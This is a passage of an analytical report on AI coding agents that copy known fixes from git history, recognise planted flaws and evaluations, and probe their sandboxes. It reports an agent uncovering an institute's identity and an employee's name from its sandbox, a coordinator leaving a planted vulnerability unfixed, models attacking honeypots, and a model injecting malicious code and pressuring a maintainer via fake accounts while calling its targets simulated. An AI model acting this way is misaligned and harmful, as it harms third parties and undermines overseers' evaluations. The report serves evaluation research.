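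SWE-bench (2025) compared submitted patches with the real fixes. In the average submission to the Verified leaderboard, 6.7% of the patches contained the real fix exactly, ignoring comments. An exact match doesn't show that the agent read the history, because it may instead have remembered the fix from training or written the obvious one-line repair.

Ignoring comments also discards useful evidence. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a task from Django, a web framework, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the fix in the history and checked that the current code lacked it. It then wrote a patch identical to that fix, including the explanatory comments.

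### Cursor's audit of 731 runs

Jain describes a larger audit at Cursor of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench-Pro at the model's maximum effort setting. An AI auditor read each problem statement and the full transcript, without knowing whether the run had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known answer.

In 57% of the runs (about 417), the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9% (about 66), it searched the history supplied with the task for the later commit that fixed the bug and copied the patch.

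The 9% leaves out runs in which the agent looked through the log and found nothing useful, so it doesn't measure how often the agent read the history. Web access may also have made searching the history unnecessary in many runs, so the figure could be higher for an agent without web access.

The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs, but most of those runs would probably have succeeded anyway. When Cursor hid the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the audited runs are the ones behind the higher score, runs that retrieved the fix contributed about 55 of the 87 points, but the score fell by only 14. The agent could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without the answer, so an agent that looks up a fix isn't necessarily stuck. Because Cursor applied both restrictions together, we can't tell how much each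 one lowered the score.

Under the same restrictions, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one. Attempts to retrieve answers became more common when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

### A program newer than its bug

In the jq task from Cursor's tests, the installed copy of jq no longer had the bug, so the agent inferred that someone had already fixed it. It then searched for the existing fix instead of working one out itself.

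The environment's task came from a 2019 issue and presented the bug as unsolved, but the installed software was newer than the issue. A builder could make every date in the git log consistent and still leave a contradiction like this elsewhere in the container.

By Jain's account, the agent correctly concluded only that a fix existed, not that it was being tested. Developers often repair an old version of a program while a newer one is installed on the same machine, so the existence of a fix does not by itself indicate a test. Jain nevertheless presents the case as an example of how an environment can help a model infer that it is in an evaluation.

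In parcel, the same observation would be misleading, because the builder added the flaw only to the copy. An installed release would handle oversized records correctly, and an agent might wrongly conclude that the developers had fixed the flaw in a later version.

### Using git and finding the answer

Agents use git far more often than they find a solution in it. All 339 runs in the audit that Rajendhran describes used git commands, most often the log, but only 49 runs (14%) retrieved the known solution. The agent reused the solution directly in 32 of those runs, and studied and relied on it without copying in the other 17. Twelve of the 49 runs also searched GitHub. Some git commands only display the agent's own edits, so not all 339 runs can be counted as reading the history.

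Grok 4.5 accounts for much of the total. It retrieved the solution in 20 of its 30 runs, while the other models together did so in 29 of 309, or about 9%.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* uses a stricter count on SWE-Bench-Pro, including a run only if the agent opened the exact fix commit and then solved the task. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 5.33%, and six of the 13 models had no such runs. These rates are minimums, because an agent can also see the fix in a long listing of changes or in a neighbouring commit.

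A third count comes from Datacurve, the company behind the coding benchmark DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve reviewed runs on SWE-Bench-Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each took the fix from the history in more than 12% of runs. Most other models ignored the history.

| Source | Model | What counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
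| CAISI | Claude Opus 4 | Opened the known fix in the history | None found in 498 |
| *Dissecting model behavior* | 13 models | Opened the exact fix commit and solved the task | 0% to 5.33% |
| Jain | Claude Opus 4.8 | Took the fix from the history | 9% |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Took the fix from the history | Over 12% each |
| Rajendhran | Many models | Retrieved the solution, sometimes through GitHub | 14% |

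The three results for Claude Opus 4.6 don't agree well, even though they come from the same benchmark. The model opened the exact fix commit in 4.67% of runs by the strict count, while Datacurve reported more than 12%. Different definitions could explain that gap. But the model's score fell by almost seven points when the AWS researchers removed the later commits, and by less than one point when Cursor removed the history and also restricted internet access. The agent programs and prompts differed, so these rates probably describe a model in a particular set-up rather than the model alone.

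Instructions can considerably change how often agents consult a repository's history. The AWS researchers told four Qwen models to read a file's history before editing it. With the later commits available, this raised Qwen3.6 27B's score from 51.40% to 66.81%. With the usual prompt and those commits removed, it scored 49.68%, so by default it had gained little from the answers in them.

A pull request number in the task can also prompt an agent to search the history. *Claw-SWE-Bench* notes that some task descriptions contained pull request identifiers, which agents could use to find the fix. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists "repository-history mining" among the agent behaviours it found. In its example, an agent searches the log to find out what pull request 8486 was. The request to audit parcel mentions no pull request or issue, so an agent would have less to search for.

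### The earlier fix in bluemonday

Searching the history is sometimes ordinary good practice. Le and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to fix a bug in bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous code from HTML. The bug was in how the library compared HTML tag names. The researchers had deliberately left the full history in place, and the bug description mentioned that the problem was a regression of an earlier issue, number 56.

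To find out how the developers had fixed the problem the first time, the agent searched the log once for the issue number. It found a commit with the same change that the developers later used for the new bug. The agent's edits followed that commit almost line for line, and its final message referred to the earlier fix. The patch passed both the test for the vulnerability and the developers' test.

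Le and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the environment. They see nothing malicious in the search, because a developer with the same task would have done the same. In their view, supplying the upstream history along with a bug effectively puts the answer in the workspace.

The argument is persuasive for bluemonday, and it is debatable whether an evaluation should prevent what the agent did. CAISI counts a solution as contaminated if the agent used information that the evaluator did not intend it to use and that would not be available in the real setting. An evaluator who wanted an original repair would not have intended the agent to find the old commit, but a real maintainer would have had it.

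The comparison with a developer is weaker when an agent copies a later fix, because a developer repairing the bug at the time couldn't have seen that fix. The environment is still largely at fault, since maintainers do check whether a newer branch has already solved a problem, and an agent that finds a finished fix has little reason to ignore it unless its instructions forbid copying.

### Fix commits and insertion commits

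These transcripts show that agents often have access to the history and that some habitually search it for answers. They aren't evidence that agents recognize planted bugs, because an agent can copy a fix without considering how the bug arose. If anything, a fix commit from a real developer suggests that the bug was genuine, since someone outside the test noticed and repaired it.

A visible insertion commit leaks the answer, because reversing it is the fix, and also provides evidence that the flaw was planted. In parcel, an agent looking only for the missing lines has to open e41b7d0 or compare the code with an earlier version. If it opens the commit, it also sees the unfamiliar author, the late date and the lack of a pull request number. It may still draw no conclusion from these details. It could treat the missing check as an ordinary regression, as the agent in bluemonday did with its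 bug, and restore the lines.

An agent is probably more likely to see an insertion commit than a later fix. By default, git's log lists only the commits that lead to the current version, so it omits later fixes, while parcel's insertion commit is the first entry. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code automatically collects summaries of the five latest commits before the model uses any tool. In parcel, "Update reader.c" would be among them. The retrieval rates for later fixes may therefore underestimate how often an agent would notice an insertion commit, though an agent that notices the commit in a list may not open it.

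Kondo and colleagues also tested how well an agent finds the commit that introduced a bug when asked to. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, the fixes for 79 real bugs in Java projects and ran each case three times. In 79.7% of the 237 runs, the agent began by searching the history and then inspected individual commits. Its F1 score was 0.771. The researchers found that some of the reference answers were wrong or ambiguous, and after they corrected or removed those cases, the score rose to 0.938.

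These runs are evidence about agents' ability to trace a known fix back to the commit that introduced the flaw. Because the agents were told to find that commit, the runs don't measure how often they would look for it unprompted.

A vague commit message might do little to hide a planted flaw. When Kondo and colleagues removed every commit message, the agent needed about a third more tool calls, but its score fell only to 0.751, a drop that could be due to chance.

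The agent's first look at the log often left out the cues that matter most for recognizing a planted flaw. In 129 of the 237 runs, it began with a compact list showing only commit identifiers and the first line of each message. In parcel, this list would show that the newest commit has no pull request number, but the agent would not see the name "dev" or the date in 2026 until it asked for more detail.

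## Whether agents recognise a planted flaw as part of a test

It is unclear whether an agent that opens parcel's insertion commit would conclude that the whole audit is a test. A search found no experiment that changes only the git history and then measures whether an agent suspects a test. The closest, *SWE-Time* (2026), gives agents either a project's full history or only the order, authors, dates and messages of its commits, but it measures how well they find the commit that caused a reported problem. The best evidence on suspicion comes from experiments that changed something else, such as the codebase, the agent's tools or the name of a directory.

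### How easily a judge can pick out an audit

Kissane and colleagues studied audits in which one model, the auditor, uses Petri to test another. The auditor plays the user, writes the tested agent's instructions and makes up the results of its tool calls. To measure how realistic the audits were, the researchers used the realism win rate, which they calculated like this:

1. Pair the transcript of one audit with a transcript of real use.
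2. Show both to a judge model, tell it that one of them comes from a test, and ask which is more realistic.
3. Repeat this with every other real transcript in the collection.
4. Work out the share of pairs in which the judge ranked the audit as the more realistic of the two.

One of their collections held 25 sessions from Kissane's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An audit that fooled the judge in 8 of the 25 pairs would have a win rate of 32%. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could do no better than guess.

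The main experiment had five scenarios with ten audits each. In every scenario the code had a real bug and a failing test, but the test also contained a condition that no fix to the code could satisfy. The user asked the agent to fix the code and leave the tests alone, so an agent that edited the test was cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the tested agent and the judge.

Across these 50 audits, using real instructions, tools and codebases raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. This made the audits much more realistic, but the judge still identified the audit in about two thirds of the pairs.

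Real instructions and tools raised the rate substantially even without real codebases, so the code accounts for only part of the gain. The git history may account for none of it. If the agent had asked for the log, the auditor would probably have had to invent one, whereas a sandbox repository would have years of real commits plus the one that planted the flaw.

To find out how the judge identified audits, Kissane and colleagues had another model read the judge's reasoning in cases where it had picked correctly. When audits used real resources, the reasoning described the transcript as "too clean" much less often, and it mentioned unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. It mentioned tool results that contradicted one another slightly more often, probably because a complicated codebase is harder for the auditor to track. These explanations all come from one scenario, and a judge's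 reasoning may not reveal what determined its choice.

A builder who borrows a long history could face the same trade-off. More commits make a repository look less like a toy, but they also create more places where the dates, changelog and code can be inconsistent.

The judge also had one advantage over the agent, because it knew that one of the two transcripts came from a test. An agent in the middle of an audit has to think of that possibility itself. Models also suspect tests where there are none. When Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate single transcripts, it sometimes confidently classed real Claude Code sessions as tests. When they paired real transcripts with each other, it tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as the tests. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias, so models seem to differ in what they find suspicious.

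### What a builder can fix and what comes with the task

A builder can change the cues that come from the environment, but removing the ones that come from the task may change what the test measures.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes an experiment that separates the effect of the environment from the effect of the task. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) collected sessions in which their own staff had used Claude Code. They had a model summarise what each person had wanted, then ran the same tasks again in a simulation with an artificial user and artificial tool results. Because the tasks were the same, a model that could tell the real sessions from the simulated ones must have noticed something about the environment.

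The models could hardly tell simulated sessions from real ones. The best of them, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, identified the simulated session in 62% of pairs, and most of the others did worse than guessing. The researchers had put considerable work into the simulation. For example, to imitate Claude Code's tools, they studied the requests it sends.

The researchers then used the same simulation for a different set of tasks. The model played a research assistant inside an AI company, with assignments such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself. This work gave it chances to sabotage safety research. All the models judged these transcripts more test-like than the real sessions, often explaining that the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. The assignments were unlike the work that the institute's staff give to Claude Code, although the simulation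 was as realistic as before.

Kissane and colleagues found the same limit in a scenario where the agent learns that a newer model is about to replace it and can edit the script that will shut it down. Even with real resources, the win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the auditor's instructions to make the story more plausible raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the real resources raised it only to 19.3%.

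An earlier attempt to disguise tests had also achieved little. The 2025 post *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* used scenarios that gave a model conflicting goals and a chance to switch off its own oversight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judge, estimated a probability of 0.90 to 0.98 that the scenarios were tests. Several kinds of rewriting, including longer prompts and deliberate typing mistakes, lowered the estimates only to 0.80 to 0.90. The judge mentioned the conflict between instructions in 97% of cases, and suspicious technical details and file paths in 43%. When the rewriting removed the conflict, the judge began to rate the scenarios as real, but they no longer tested anything.

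A reader of the post objected that these probabilities may not change gradually. In the reader's experiments, recent Claude models tended to give either a high or a low estimate, so a small drop might mean that a scenario was close to passing as real. Another reader pointed out that asking a model whether it is in a test is a strong hint that it is.

The distinction suggests where improving the git history around a planted flaw would help. An audit for memory errors is an ordinary request, so the late commit by "dev" in parcel could be one of the few things that look wrong, and a better history might make a difference. In a scenario about shutdown or sabotage, even a perfect history would probably change little. The flaw itself can also look planted. A missing length check looks like any other bug, but the confusing backdoor that the AIxCC organisers planted in systemd would look deliberate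 in any commit. These conclusions about git history are guesses, because the experiments they draw on didn't vary it.

The 62% may also be out of date, since the models in that comparison date from 2025. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, covers newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, in 297 scenarios. When asked, all the models reliably told the scenarios from real use. These were again sabotage scenarios, though, so the result doesn't show whether newer models could also recognise a simulated session of ordinary coding.

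### Noticing without being asked

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not raise the possibility unprompted. In the institute's case study, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. When prompted, both models could pick out the sabotage scenarios, and Opus 4.5 was slightly better at it.

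A model that mentions a possible test doesn't necessarily believe it is in one. The models often raised the possibility, carried on with the task and later reasoned as if the situation were real. A model's silence is even weaker evidence of what it believes. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

Searching an agent's transcript for the word "test" could therefore mislead a builder in two ways. In the parcel audit, an agent might write that the commit looks like a planted exercise and then forget about it, or it might recognise the exercise without mentioning it.

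### A sandbox with too much in it, or too little

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (April 2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and told it to find out how and why it was there. At first it could reach outside networks only through internal proxies, which gave it access to language models.

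The agent identified the institute from domain names in the network settings and security certificates. It used a username in the container's settings to find an employee's full name. One request to an internal service returned the names of more than a thousand customised models, from which the agent pieced together a timeline of the institute's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information. It also concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

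These discoveries are much stronger evidence of a test than anything in parcel's log. A maintainer can plausibly make a late, unreviewed commit, but few ordinary software projects run inside the network of an organisation that tests AI. A git history could be equally revealing if, for instance, a builder who never set a name in Git left a laboratory's hostname in the insertion commit.

The instructions in the experiment were to investigate, so it shows what a determined agent can find. An agent fixing a bug has less reason to inspect security certificates. The experiment also involved no planted flaw, and the published findings don't mention git.

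AISI warns that removing anything that could identify the researchers may not hide the test from agents, because an empty environment can itself signal a test. The institute didn't compare an empty sandbox with a filled one, so the warning is a judgement based on experience.

A builder who reduces a mature project to a single commit may remove one reason for suspicion and create another. This is an inference, since nobody has measured how agents react to single-commit repositories. Agents that saw many such repositories in training, as the model trained by Wei and colleagues did, could react more strongly than a human would, or could find a single commit so familiar that they don't notice it.

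The rest of the container probably matters too. A repository with a single commit is more believable as an imported source archive if it sits in a directory full of other work than if it is the only thing on the machine.

### A directory named "vulnfactory"

*Contaminated by Design*, from the security company Contrast Security, gives the clearest account of an agent treating a flaw as part of a test. It describes an experiment with a team of AI agents: several reviewers, a coordinator that assessed their findings, and an implementer that made the repairs. The code under review had a server-side request forgery flaw, which let an attacker make the server send requests of the attacker's choosing.

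Three reviewers independently found the planted flaw, and each rated it critical and described a concrete attack. But the implementer didn't fix it, because the coordinator had decided that it was "intentional per the spec and per the research purpose of the repository".

The code was in a directory under `/repo-staging/vulnfactory/`, named after the company's research project on vulnerabilities that agents generate. The company concluded that the coordinator had taken the name as a sign that this was a research exercise and had treated the flaw as material for study. In later runs, after the company changed "vulnfactory" to "work", the coordinator accepted the findings and the implementer repaired the flaw.

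This is one vendor's report of its own experiment, and the vendor doesn't say how many runs it did before or after the change. Agents often behave differently from one run to the next, so if the coordinator overruled the reviewers only once, the later runs might have gone well under the old name too. The coordinator's explanation also mentioned the specification, which the vendor doesn't discuss. But the reasoning refers directly to the repository's research purpose, and the directory name is a likely source of that idea.

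If Contrast Security's explanation is right, the agents found the dangerous flaw easily, but the coordinator recognised that it had been planted as part of a test and so left it in place. A researcher who saw only the unrepaired code could have mistaken this for a lack of skill. The company says it discovered the cause only by reading the reasoning carefully, and warns that it would have been easy to publish a wrong conclusion about the model's reliability.

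The company lists commit messages among the things that could have the same effect, but it didn't test any. A message such as "add vulnerability for benchmark" would be fairly comparable to "vulnfactory", because the purpose is explicit in both. With "Update reader.c", an agent would have to combine the message with the date, the author and the missing pull request number to come close to the coordinator's conclusion. The case is therefore decent evidence that an explicit label can change what agents do, but weak evidence that the subtler cues in parcel would.

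### Whether recognition changes what agents do

Researchers who worry about recognition can cite that case as a distorted result. Results could also be distorted the other way, if an agent works more carefully or behaves better because it thinks someone is grading it. In its April study of sabotage, AISI found no model that sabotaged research spontaneously, but it couldn't rule out that the models had behaved well because they knew they were in a test.

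The other interpretation is that recognising a test often makes little difference to what an agent does. In Kissane and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated at about the same rate in the more realistic audits as in the others. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the more realistic ones, but the uncertainty was large.

That result does not rule out a sizeable effect. If the agent cheated in about 20% of the default audits, then with 50 audits on each side, a difference of less than about 16 percentage points would not be statistically significant. The improved audits were also still fairly easy to recognise, and Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test. If so, raising the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% might still have left the agent far from the point where its behaviour would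 change.

Further evidence for this reading comes from research on honeypots, the fake files and services that defenders plant to catch intruders. "Honeyquest for LLMs", a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai, tested 21 models on 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and server logs. The models marked the lines they would attack and the lines that looked like traps. According to the company's summary, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the models attacked the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human security testers in an earlier study.

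When a model voiced suspicion of a trap in its reasoning, it attacked in 73.4% of cases and avoided the trap in only 20%. Models that voiced suspicion more often were not noticeably better at avoiding traps. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised them in only 10% and attacked 68%. Across all 21 models, the correlation between recognising traps and avoiding them was 0.08. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5, so recognition could still have a moderate benefit.

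The examples in the summary also raise doubts about what the 73.4% includes. Kimi K2.5 correctly dismissed two lines as decoys, then attacked another that it thought was a genuine server but was also a trap. Claude Opus 4.8 attacked a planted line after remarking that nothing there looked like deliberate bait. Of the three quotations attributed to a particular model, only the one from Claude Opus 4.7 shows a model attacking a line it suspected, because it thought the line was worth a try. If the figure counts many cases like Kimi's, it overstates how often models attack a line they suspect is a trap.

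The models had little reason to hold back. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) explains that each model answered a single prompt without tools or memory, so marking a trap for attack set off no alarm that could end its mission. The same post describes a conflicting result from the security company Tracebit, which found that merely telling AI attackers there might be decoys sharply reduced their success. The effect was large for Claude Opus 4.7, which had knowingly taken a risk in the other study. Nobody has yet worked out whether the results differ because of the environment, the prompts or the kinds of decoy.

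Honeypots are also a better comparison for recognising a planted flaw than for recognising a test. Real defenders use honeypots, so an attacker can recognise one without suspecting that the whole system is an experiment. An agent that notices parcel's planted flaw is in a similar position, except that its job is to report the flaw, and reporting it isn't a mistake just because it was planted.

In a more serious case, an agent wrongly believed that its victims were part of a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by people unconnected to the evaluation. It created fake accounts to put pressure on a maintainer, though no real-world harm followed (AISI, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation,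 in which the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated.

If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, the attacks should have stopped where it thought the people were real. But it often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its claim that "this is only a simulation" may therefore have been more an excuse than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

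The same caution applies to the coordinator at Contrast Security. It said it left the flaw alone because of the repository's purpose, and the later runs under a neutral name are stronger evidence for that explanation than its statement alone. The equivalent check for a flaw planted in a git history would be to run the same audit with and without the commit that reveals the planting, then compare what the agent does, regardless of what it writes about being tested.

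The effect of recognition probably also depends on what the builder wants to measure. If the parcel audit measures whether an agent can find a missing length check, an agent that suspects a test still has good reason to report the missing check. But an agent that thinks "dev" is a researcher has no reason to warn the user that "dev" may be an intruder. If the builder wants to measure whether the agent would give that warning, its silence would reveal little about what it would do in a real project.
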